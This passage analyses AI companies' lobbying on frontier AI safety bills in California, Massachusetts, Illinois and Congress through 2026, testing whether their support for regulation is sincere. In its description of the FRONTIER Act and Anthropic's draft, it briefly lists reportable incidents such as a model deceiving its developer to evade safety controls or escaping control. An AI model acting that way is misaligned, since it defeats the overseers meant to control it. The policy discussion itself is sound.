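Also on 21 August, OpenAI wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that rules for frontier models affect national security and should therefore come from the federal government. He cited the federal government's expertise on weapons, as OpenAI did again in 2026, and said that states competing for the same few experts would weaken the national effort. OpenAI (2024) also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

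OpenAI did not ask for any amendments in its letter. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill." He was nearly right. OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing the safety plans, but only because it wanted federal agencies to do it. OpenAI had read the amended bill, since it mentioned the new Board of Frontier Models, but the amendments made no difference because they could not turn a state law into a federal one.

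The amendment test therefore gives no evidence about OpenAI's good faith in 2024. The same-content test is more useful. OpenAI named three federal bills it supported, which would have backed a federal AI safety institute, given researchers access to computing power and paid for AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required developers to write a safety plan or submit to an audit.

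The next day two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders (*Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, 2024). They pointed out that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it." They said the company's complaints didn't "seem in good faith." They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had named specific concerns, asked for changes (some of which they disagreed with) and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial.

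OpenAI's letter from the day before already contained an answer to the charge. Kwon wrote that the company had always been clear about its support for *federal* regulation. Altman had asked the US Senate, not California, for a licensing agency, so opposing a state bill doesn't contradict his request.

But Saunders and Kokotajlo pointed out that if Congress ever passed a meaningful law, it could override California's, so SB 1047 would not have blocked the federal rules OpenAI wanted. They also argued that OpenAI had already promised most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. A company can reasonably object to a state attorney general enforcing its voluntary promises, but that is an objection to enforcement, and OpenAI could have asked for changes to that part of the bill.

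The two men had left OpenAI because they no longer trusted it, and they complained that it had threatened to take away valuable shares from departing employees who criticized it. They knew the company well but were not neutral. Their letter is better evidence of weaknesses in OpenAI's arguments, which anyone can check, than of its motives.

Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the warning about companies leaving the state a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company serving Californians, wherever it was based. A company therefore couldn't escape the bill by moving, but it might still stop releasing some models in California, another possibility OpenAI raised.

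### Google, Meta and the others

Google's registered position, "oppose unless amended," implies that some version of SB 1047 would have satisfied the company. A Reuters story in ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had both written to Wiener with concerns, and that Meta thought the bill could make California unfavorable to AI development and deployment. To apply the test to them, an observer would need those letters and anything either company wrote after the August amendments.

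| | First position found | Main objection | Could an amendment meet it? | Position after the amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support if amended | Penalties before any harm | Yes, and legislators partly did | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs |
| OpenAI | Opposed (21 August) | Congress should act instead | No | Opposed |
| Google | Oppose unless amended | To be filled in from its letter | Its registration implies yes | None found |
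| Meta | Concerns | Bad for AI development in California | Depends on the provisions it named | None found |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Opposed (22 August) | Premature, duplicates federal work | No | Asked for a veto |

Google's and Meta's first positions don't show what they thought of the amended bill. Anthropic also refused to support the bill in July, but had changed its mind by late August.

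### Which faults did outsiders see?

An objection is more credible if people with nothing to gain from it also make it. Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, two Democrats who represented parts of Silicon Valley in Congress, are a useful comparison because they worked on AI policy and did not speak for a developer, though their districts depended on the industry. On 15 August 2024, they and six other California members of Congress wrote to Newsom with serious concerns about SB 1047. Four days later, after the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the state Assembly that the bill's author had made "great improvements," but that they still opposed the bill.

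They agreed with Anthropic that the science of AI safety was immature, and went further, arguing that there was too little evidence for such a restrictive law. Like OpenAI, they thought Congress should handle the issue. They had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal preemption, so they did not object to every state law on this ground. OpenAI cited Lofgren's opposition in its own letter, so the two objections are not entirely independent.

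Lofgren and Eshoo also feared that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. They pointed out that Californians could still download a model released in another state. This objection suited Meta, which released its main models openly at the time. But they also feared that the bill would entrench large AI companies at the expense of small ones, an argument a large developer would be unlikely to make for its own benefit.

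Outsiders disagreed with the industry about whistleblower protections. Anthropic called the protections too broad and open to abuse, while Lofgren, Eshoo, Saunders and Kokotajlo supported them. Anthropic may still have been right that some of the language could expose trade secrets. But an observer should want more evidence for a complaint that comes mainly from employers.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September for reasons that only partly matched the companies'. He objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and that it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on more evidence. But he rejected OpenAI's main argument. He wrote "I disagree" to those who said California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and added that a California-only approach might well be justified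 if Congress did nothing. A company whose main objection was that states should stay out could not claim the veto vindicated it.

### SB 53: a narrower bill

After the veto, Newsom asked three academic and policy experts to lead a working group on frontier models. It reported in June 2025, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, partly on its recommendations. The bill would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, though the state would not decide what the framework contained. These developers would also have to publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents.

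Legislators then narrowed SB 53 further to answer its opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed 13 concessions in its analysis of 11 September 2025. Among other things, legislators:

- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million
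- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- stopped protecting contractors who report dangers
- let developers keep their risk assessments of internally used models out of public view

Anthropic had endorsed the bill three days earlier. The bill did much of what Anthropic had requested in 2024. For example, it allowed 15 days to report most incidents and created no new agency to set safety standards. So Anthropic again acted consistently with its objections, this time by giving full support. Anthropic (2025) explained that AI would keep advancing even if Washington had not reached agreement.

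However, SB 53, the bill Anthropic endorsed, demanded less of it than the one it had offered to endorse in 2024. Its August 2024 letter named three essential elements of a good law, including an incentive stronger than public disapproval, such as liability for catastrophes. Without that incentive, Anthropic warned, companies could publish very weak plans. SB 53 requires companies to follow their plans but caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with $500 million in revenue. Anthropic said that it and many of its competitors already did what the bill required. Its 2025 list of future improvements included more detail about safety tests and letting regulators update the rules, but not liability.

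Anthropic also became more critical of SB 1047 in hindsight. In August 2024 it praised the amended bill for letting each company decide the details of its safety plan. A year later it criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts." It may have meant the bill before the amendments, but an observer should record both descriptions.

The committee's lists of supporters and opponents do not include OpenAI, Google or Meta, though according to the analysis, some groups might not have had time to update their positions. OpenAI had argued in 2024 that Congress should act instead of the states. SB 53 was narrower but still a state bill, so there is no reason to expect that OpenAI would have supported it.

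### The associations' remaining complaints

The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet still opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. Their joint letter discussed the amendments of 5 September, so they had read the latest version. They thanked Wiener for improving the bill but listed more faults, most of which an amendment could fix. For example, they wanted the bill to give developers 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine, and to state that a developer isn't responsible for a model someone else has substantially modified.

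Some of these complaints look weaker when compared with the bill:

| The associations' complaint | What the bill provided |
|---|---|
| It covered only developers with $500 million in revenue | Smaller developers of frontier models also had to report incidents and publish basic information |
| It imposed a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error | $1 million was the maximum, and the amount depended on how serious the violation was |
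| Developers might not know all the facts within 15 days | Developers could amend a report later |

The associations' first complaint, that the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, still has some merit. The working group had also warned against thresholds based on company size. The bill would not cover a small firm at all if it trained a dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold. Newsom had made a similar criticism of SB 1047.

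Yet Newsom signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest models. His concern about smaller ones was probably sincere, but it was not enough to make him veto a bill that met his other conditions. An objector can name five faults in a bill when fixing only two would win their support, and it is often impossible to tell which two until somebody fixes them.

A legislator could at least act on the associations' list. They had raised some of the same points in July and during the debate on SB 1047, so they weren't inventing new objections each time the bill changed. But no one knows whether they would have supported SB 53 with a 60-day grace period, because legislators passed it without one.

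### When an amendment removes the rule

A company can pass the amendment test too easily if its requests would remove most of the bill's substance. In the earlier numerical example, Company B wanted no rules at all. Facing a likely bill at 8 on the strictness scale, it could ask for ten amendments that brought the bill down to 2 and then praise the result. It would pass the test because it dropped its opposition once it got the changes it asked for.

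To guard against this, an observer can ask whether each amendment changes how a duty works or removes it. An amendment that lets developers correct an incident report later leaves the duty to report in place. Removing the audits from SB 53 left no outside check on whether companies followed their frameworks, even though the working group had emphasized independent evaluation.

Some removals are easy to miss because they look like better definitions. Under SB 53's final text, the theft of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A company whose most powerful model was stolen would therefore have no duty under that clause to tell the state until someone was hurt or killed.

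It would be unfair to assume that a company asked for every change that helped it. The committee wrote that legislators made the concessions "to address opposition concerns," but it did not match each one to an opponent. Only the letters can show who asked for what. For example, legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, a change that the letters show Anthropic had requested for SB 1047 the year before.

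Legislators sometimes fix only part of what a company objected to. They abolished SB 1047's Frontier Model Division but created a board and let another agency set binding requirements for auditors. Anthropic thought this arrangement might work well or badly depending on who ran it. If a company in that position had kept opposing the bill, an observer could not have called it insincere, because the original fault partly remained in the new arrangement.

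### Massachusetts

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate took up the kind of outside check that California had removed. On the 24th, it passed a $575 million economic development bill that included AI rules, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). Leading developers would have to let independent evaluators assess their models for catastrophic risks at least once every 120 days. No other state requires this. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to stop a company from developing AI.

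*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." This fits what Anthropic wrote in 2024, when it suggested third-party auditors as one way to keep rules adaptable and said stricter rules might make sense in two or three years. The endorsement is also better evidence than Anthropic's support for SB 53, because the proposal's requirement goes beyond any existing state law.

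OpenAI opposed the evaluations in the Massachusetts bill, saying they would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks that worried legislators. It wanted the state to copy Illinois, which requires a yearly audit of whether a company follows its own safety rules. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that in August OpenAI warned legislators in letters that "fragmented oversight" would have an "unhappy result."

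Google also opposed the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. This section still needs Google's reasons, taken from its own statements.

In 2024, OpenAI told Wiener that rules for frontier models had to come from the federal government, but now it was recommending one state's frontier safety law to another. That is a real concession, though it came as late as OpenAI's praise for SB 53, and it means OpenAI can no longer reject a state bill just because it comes from a state.

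This time OpenAI did name a change it wanted, but the change would remove the new duty. The Massachusetts proposal already includes a yearly compliance review similar to the one in Illinois, so copying Illinois would mean deleting the risk evaluations. In Fowler's comparison, an Illinois auditor checks whether a company keeps its own promises, while a Massachusetts evaluator would judge whether the model is dangerous even if the company has kept them.

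Legislators could address OpenAI's concern about delay without deleting the evaluations. They could let a company release a defensive cybersecurity model while the evaluators are still working, or require evaluations less often. The Massachusetts Senate's amendment, *Senate No. 3224*, has a different schedule, requiring developers to update a risk report at least every 180 days and undergo a yearly outside audit of compliance. If OpenAI rejected evaluations on any schedule, it would be objecting to outsiders judging the risks rather than to the delay. It could defend that view, but it would need a different argument, perhaps that good evaluators are scarce.

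The state House passed its version of the economic bill by 148 votes to 2, without any AI rules. Negotiators from both chambers had been trying to agree on a single text since 30 July and had not done so by early December. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, noted that the bill will expire if they don't finish by 5 January. Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI rules out of her original proposal, would also have to accept them. The bill also contains a disputed change to a tax rebate law, so if it fails, the AI companies may have had little to do with it.

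## Reading the bill the company proposes instead

When OpenAI asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois's AI law, it offered legislators a text to use in place of their own. A proposed bill is better evidence of what a company wants than a statement of principles. Many different laws would satisfy a call for "independent evaluation," but whoever writes the bill has to decide who chooses the evaluator, who pays, and what happens if the evaluator finds a danger. Once a company has made those choices in writing, legislators can hold it to them.

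A company's proposed bill can still mislead. It may be an opening offer, only as much as the company thinks can pass, or an attempt to draw support away from a stricter bill, as the American Medical Association's small program for the elderly poor was in 1960. Observers should therefore compare the bill with existing laws, the strictest rival bill and the company's earlier promises.

### A checklist, applied to Virginia's privacy law

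The table lists eight questions to ask about any proposed text. The last column gives the answers for the Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act, which Governor Ralph Northam signed on 2 March 2021.

| Question | Why it matters | Virginia's law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | A threshold can leave out most of an industry | Businesses handling data on 100,000 Virginians a year, or 25,000 if they earn over half their revenue from selling data |
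| What must they do? | Publishing a plan is easier than meeting a standard | Let people see, correct, delete and copy their data and opt out of its sale; get consent for sensitive data |
| Who checks? | A checker whom the company picks and pays has a reason to please it | The company assesses its own riskier uses of data; the attorney general can ask to see the assessment |
| Who can stop a product? | An official who needs a court order first will act more slowly | The attorney general, through a court |
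| What are the penalties? | A fine can be smaller than the profit from breaking the law | Up to $7,500 per violation, if the company hasn't fixed it within 30 days |
| Can individuals sue? | If not, enforcement depends on one office's budget and priorities | No |
| What happens to other laws? | A weak federal bill can remove strong state laws | Exempts data that several federal privacy laws already cover |
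| When does it start? | A late start allows preparation, but also time to reopen the law | 1 January 2023 |

By Reuters's account, Amazon drafted the bill. Microsoft supported it too, and it closely resembled a bill that Microsoft had backed in Washington State.

Under the Virginia law, a company may collect only data that is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes it has disclosed. As under the SECURE Data Act, this lets a company set its own limits on collection through its privacy policy. The law also counts only an exchange of data for money as a sale, so the right to opt out of sales doesn't apply when a company trades data for another company's services.

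Colorado passed a similar law that summer, Utah and Connecticut followed in 2022, and most states with comprehensive privacy laws now use Virginia's basic structure.

Supporters can point out that Virginians had few of these rights before 2021, and that a company can serve several states with one system if their laws share definitions. A mild first law can also be a starting point for stricter ones. Colorado required companies to honor a browser setting that opts a person out everywhere, and Maryland kept much of the structure of Virginia's law but set a stricter limit on data collection.

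But states can also weaken a model, as Utah did. Once several states copy a company's text, supporters can present it as the normal way to protect privacy and call anything stricter an outlier. The US Chamber of Commerce did something similar in 2024. After the American Privacy Rights Act stalled, it named Virginia's law as an example for Congress.

Amazon's own position on the two main federal privacy bills is hard to find, but the Virginia bill suggests that the company would accept opt-outs, consent requirements for sensitive data and an attorney general who can seek fines. The bill gives less reason to think Amazon would accept private lawsuits or a limit on data collection that it couldn't set for itself. Legislators may have changed parts of Amazon's draft, so the enacted law only approximates what the company asked for.

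### Two bills in Illinois

Illinois had two bills on frontier AI in 2026. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would limit developers' liability, and Anthropic opposed it.

A limit on liability can be worth more to a company than the duties in the same bill cost it. Suppose a developer sees a 1 in 200 chance each year of losing a $2 billion lawsuit. Full protection from such lawsuits is worth an average of $10 million a year to that developer. If the bill's safety duties cost it $3 million a year, it comes out $7 million ahead, even though the bill regulates it. (These figures are invented, and say nothing about what SB 3444 was worth to OpenAI.)

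There is a serious argument for some limit on liability. A developer can't foresee everything that strangers will do with a general-purpose model, and the fear of an enormous judgment might keep useful models off the market. Legislators could also offer protection to companies that obey strict rules. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how strict the rules are and who checks that companies follow them.

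SB 315 became Illinois's frontier safety law. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported in May that the bill had passed the state House unanimously and that Governor JB Pritzker would sign it. It has the same transparency rules as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, adds yearly audits, and covers only the largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, which Transformer took as a sign that they didn't expect it to be onerous.

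OpenAI could support both bills without contradicting itself, because a company can want both audits and protection from lawsuits. But anyone who looked only at its endorsement of SB 315 would have missed the second aim. Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 fits the federal framework it published in June, in which it wrote that obeying a federal safety law should not by itself protect a developer from liability.

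Two industry groups that Andreessen Horowitz backs were less consistent. The American Innovators Network opposed SB 315. Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, expressed support only after the bill had passed. Like Leading the Future's support for the final RAISE Act, this endorsement came too late to show much.

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supported SB 315, told Transformer that safety advocates would have "a stronger hand to play" in Congress once states had stronger laws. Stronger state laws also give companies a reason to care about the federal text. A company can endorse a state's audit requirement and then propose a federal law that replaces it with an easier one.

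### The FRONTIER Act as a yardstick

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Most critics compared it with the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

The FRONTIER Act would require every developer that trains a model above the bill's computing threshold to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Three kinds of incident count even if nobody gets hurt: someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the developer loses control of a model, or a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. Larger developers would also have to join a public federal register and disclose who owns them.

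The Secretary of Commerce's emergency power to suspend a model covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters because its most capable model may be unreleased. The government has to prove its case at the company's hearing, and the Secretary must lift the suspension order once the risk has passed. Breaking the order could cost $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

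The bill also has gaps. It lacks the whistleblower protections that an earlier draft contained. Officials investigating an incident could not demand documents, and the bill provides no money for the new office. Only the outside bodies that assess the largest developers, probably about five companies, would have to alert the Commerce Department to an imminent danger. An alternative bill could therefore differ from the FRONTIER Act and still be better.

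### What Anthropic's draft would do

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the main terms of the leaked draft. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours.

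Commerce would then have to decide whether to go to court. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the department would need to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question without deferring to either, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public.

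| | FRONTIER Act (July version) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of evaluators | Federal license for those assessing the largest developers | None; evaluators certify themselves |
| Power to block a model | Commerce can suspend it, and the company can then challenge the order | Commerce must first persuade a federal court |
| Harm that justifies blocking | At least 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
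| State laws | Blocked on transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Blocked on the same subjects; states also could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

The thresholds in Anthropic's draft, which got a lot of attention in news reports, are hardly weaker than those in the bill its critics preferred. Under either bill, the government could not use its emergency power against a model that was likely to help someone kill 40 people and cause $900 million in damage. The bills differ more in who evaluates a model and who has to act before anyone can stop it.

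### The criticisms

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on AI law, criticized the lack of licensing. In a comment that Hashim quotes, he predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." The ban on payments tied to results wouldn't solve this problem, because a strict auditor would lose customers to a lenient one even if no developer asked for a particular result.

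Illinois doesn't seem to license its auditors either, since Transformer listed accreditation in May as something states might add next. So Anthropic's draft would have kept states from adding a protection rather than removed an existing one, and it would have given Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators itself.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry." He pointed out that it would require the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. That requirement would give the developer's lawyers an extra argument that the government's lawyers would lack, though the judge would presumably hear about the danger of leaving the model available anyway, because Commerce would have to prove it.

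Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model. A state can currently try to stop a dangerous model under its own law. The draft would take away that option, and federal officials seeking an order would have to meet a demanding test.

Hashim, who edits and writes for the AI newsletter Transformer, also called the draft rigid because Commerce could never define what makes a model safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. He found this indefensible from a company whose co-founder had recently said that AI might be fully able to improve itself within a year. But he said the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its security rules and in how it handled escaped models and AI systems that do AI research.

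His explanation was that the Trump administration had targeted Anthropic, and the company was now protecting itself. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. These are guesses about motive, but a company in that position would have a good reason to want a judge involved, because an official who could suspend any model could use that power to punish a company for its politics.

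### Anthropic's first reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered within days. He said that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's June framework written as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything the company hoped would become law (quoted at length in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

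Cimino promised to revise the preemption language. The company wanted it to be clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. On blocking, he defended using courts but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used." He said the harm thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

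Mowshowitz objected that when a company circulates a bill, people understand it as a request, even if the company would like more. A legislator reading Anthropic's text could reasonably conclude that the company would be content with it. The objection is strong because a weak bill from the developer best known for supporting regulation gives other companies a reason to resist anything stricter.

He also rejected Cimino's comparison with emergency orders in workplace safety, noting that even there a court can temporarily stop a dangerous practice without first notifying the employer. Because a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, he wanted the government to be able to take a model down before arguing about it. He acknowledged that officials could abuse this power or the threat of it, but he thought a formal procedure that companies could quickly challenge in court would be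 better than the government's ad hoc action against Anthropic's model Fable 5 earlier in the year.

### The draft and Anthropic's own framework

In October an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The framework is public, so anyone can check this claim against it.

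In that framework, Anthropic (2026) had warned about "evaluator shopping," the problem Bullock described, in which companies look for the evaluator that will ask the least of them. To prevent it, the company suggested that the government publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing them, rate their work, and perhaps assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random. None of the reporting on the draft mentions these safeguards, and Hashim found no standards or licensing in it.

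The framework also called for an agency to review at least once a year which developers the law covers, and suggested that the agency could use its rules to keep other guidance current. According to Hashim, the draft was much less flexible.

Under the framework, Congress should override state law only if the federal system "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework." Even then, Congress should override state law only for the specific functions it had chosen to take over. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for preemption to be "surgical." A draft that left out the framework's stronger measures did not meet Anthropic's own condition for overriding state laws, including SB 53 and SB 315, both of which the company had endorsed.

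The blocking provision is easier to defend. One of the framework's options was that an agency could act only by filing a lawsuit, so Anthropic did not break a promise by choosing a court. But the framework also described a compromise for emergencies, in which the government could act at once and the restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. That would have met much of Mowshowitz's objection while still protecting a company from a hostile official.

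### Amodei's answer

Bullock wrote about the subject again in December. He said Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying reasonable things about safety legislation, but that it was time to judge the company by its actions, according to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). Dario Amodei replied on 7 December in a long post, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) reproduces in full in Chinese translation.

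Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes: his team had packaged the language as what looked like a complete bill, and the preemption text was too broad. He had not read the draft because he didn't consider it a serious attempt to pass a law. He wrote that if it had been one, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington talking to members of Congress.

Amodei's account is hard to reconcile with what the company said in October, when its spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." Amodei now described the text as less than a first draft, and not even the starting point for negotiating a full safety law. Both statements could be true if Anthropic wanted Congress to adopt these policies as one part of a larger law. But the congressional offices that received the draft needed to know that, and only the messages Anthropic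 sent with it could show whether they did.

Amodei hadn't read the draft, which makes it more plausible that the preemption clause was a mistake. The draft was still Anthropic's own act, because the company's staff wrote it and gave it to legislators. One might also expect hasty mistakes to make some provisions stricter than the framework and others more lenient. The known departures, on evaluators, updates and preemption, all made the rules lighter for developers or harder to strengthen. However, critics were looking for weaknesses, and someone who compared the two texts line by line might find exceptions.

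Amodei's stronger defense is the rest of the company's record. He wrote that Anthropic had put most of its policy effort in 2025 and 2026 into fighting federal attempts to override state laws and helping states pass their own. By his account, the company drafted a stronger version of SB 53 before the bill's author compromised to get at least one other large developer to stay neutral. He said it then pushed for bills stricter than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and he believed it had played a key part in passing the Illinois law.

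Some of this is easy to confirm, since Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 315 and praised the Massachusetts proposal months before the leak. Other parts happened in private, as Amodei acknowledged. The sponsors of the five state bills could say what Anthropic asked for, and whether it pressed for the strict provisions or only for some bill. The early draft of SB 53 would be especially useful because it could show whether Anthropic wanted liability or larger fines before the bill's author compromised.

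Amodei also claimed that Anthropic was the first large AI company to support moving beyond transparency to mandatory tests that could block releases. Sam Altman had already asked for licensing in 2023, though Anthropic's proposal was much more detailed.

Amodei argued that a law letting courts review an agency's decisions may sound lenient but be strict in practice. An agency that must justify its decisions to a judge is often more rigorous than one with unlimited power over releases, which doesn't have to follow a careful process and so may approve models too easily. He said Anthropic had some bias, but asked critics not to dismiss its practical experience.

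That is a reasonable argument for judicial review, and it could well apply to routine approvals. It is less convincing as an argument for requiring officials to get a court order before acting in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act also makes the government prove its case, but at a hearing after the suspension. This keeps much of the discipline Amodei wants without leaving the model running in the meantime.

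### The November proposals

A week before this exchange, Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay with principles for AI legislation. In his reply to Bullock he listed its five elements and promised that Anthropic would support them:

- companies assess their own risks
- outside testing and audits are mandatory
- evaluators work inside companies with access similar to an employee's
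- companies wait for a period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one
- the government can delay or block a model that poses serious safety risks

He also wrote that federal law should serve mainly as a floor for the states.

The November proposals go well beyond the October draft. An evaluator who works inside a company can notice problems that a periodic visitor would miss, and the waiting period is a new kind of duty. Cimino had said in October that some of Amodei's ideas on slowing development were too new for the company to know whether they could become law. So they aren't necessarily a retreat under criticism, though the change on preemption looks more like one.

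The essay's timing makes its principles somewhat weaker evidence of what Anthropic wants. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted that it appeared as Democrats prepared to take control of Congress and perhaps pass stricter AI laws. Trahan had already changed the FRONTIER Act's ceiling to a floor. Anthropic's June framework is better evidence, because the company asked for government power over releases when Congress seemed much less likely to grant it.

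*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the essay's reception as chilly. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture." Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control over their own regulation and use it for their benefit, often against competitors. After Amodei's December post, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, listed six steps toward capture, beginning with chief executives drafting the laws that will govern them. He judged AI to be at about the third step.

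The charge deserves a serious answer, because Anthropic drafted legislative text, gave money to a political group and lobbied in several states at once. Sacks has also argued that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more heavily, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

Anthropic's June framework covers a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. A startup that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, earned $100 million a year and spent $300 million a year on AI research would therefore be exempt. The FRONTIER Act would require the same startup to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A company that mainly wanted to burden small rivals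 probably wouldn't prefer the framework that exempts them.

Some versions of the charge fit better. A waiting period would slow Anthropic, but it could also keep competitors from catching up while Anthropic is ahead. Rules for large developers could still affect small firms that build on their models. The October draft would have suited every large developer, because developers would choose and pay their own evaluators and states could not strengthen the federal law. That would be capture by the whole industry rather than by one company against its rivals, which is closer to what Bullock and Calvin feared than to what Sacks alleged.

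In October Cimino promised a revised text on preemption. In December Amodei was no longer sure that Anthropic would draft legislative language again, and thought an informal framework might be more useful to members of Congress. He said the company would support bills or propose amendments depending on how well the bills matched the November principles. If the sponsors reintroduce the FRONTIER Act in January, Anthropic will have to say whether it accepts letting the Commerce Department suspend a model before going to court. If it asks for a change, the wording of its amendment will show how much of the October draft it still wants.

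## Weighing the evidence and avoiding false verdicts

In 2024 Anthropic dropped much of its opposition to SB 1047 after legislators met some of its requests. In 2026 its staff circulated a federal bill that was weaker than the company's own framework. Many companies have mixed records like this, so an observer who has run each test still has to decide how much weight to give each result.

### The likelihood ratio

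A company that endorses AI regulation as a tactic would oppose any bill that imposes real duties. A company that endorses it sincerely would accept some bill of this kind, and would drop its objections once legislators fixed the faults it had named.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the endorsement is a tactic, divided by its probability if the endorsement is sincere. A ratio above 1 favors the tactic, a ratio below 1 favors sincerity, and a ratio of 1 is no help. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability:

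odds afterward = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The probabilities in this example are illustrative. An observer starts with even odds that a company's endorsement of regulation is a tactic rather than sincere, then learns that the company opposed all five AI bills in its log. A company using its endorsement as a tactic would oppose all five with probability 0.8, and a sincere one with probability 0.3. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7, so the odds become about 2.7 to 1, and the probability that the endorsement is a tactic rises from 50 to about 73 percent.

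Legislators then make the changes the company requested in one of the bills, but the company still opposes it. The probability of this is 0.7 if the endorsement is a tactic and 0.1 if it is sincere, a ratio of 7. The odds that the endorsement is a tactic rise to about 18.7 to 1, a probability of about 95 percent.

If the company had dropped its opposition instead, the probabilities would be 0.3 and 0.9, a ratio of one third. The probability of a tactic would fall from 73 to 47 percent, slightly below where it started. With these numbers, the company's opposition to all five bills counts for less than its dropping one objection when it said it would.

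### How far the result depends on the inputs

The 95 percent looks precise, but modest changes to the assumptions can move it a long way:

| Assumption changed | Tactic, after five opposed bills | Tactic, after it stays opposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 95% |
| The observer starts at 20%, not 50% | 40% | 82% |
| A sincere company opposes all five with probability 0.6, not 0.3 | 57% | 90% |
| The repairs were partial, so a sincere company stays opposed with probability 0.4, not 0.1 | 73% | 82% |
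| All three changes | 25% | 37% |

The 0.3 is the most doubtful number. If a sincere company has an 80 percent chance of disliking any one bill, and its reasons differ each time, it will oppose all five about 33 percent of the time (0.8^5). But if all five are state bills and the company wants a federal law, it has the same reason every time. The probability that it opposes all five is then close to 0.8, the same as for a tactical company, and the ratio is 1. A long record of opposing state bills can therefore be almost no evidence of whether a company is sincere or tactical.

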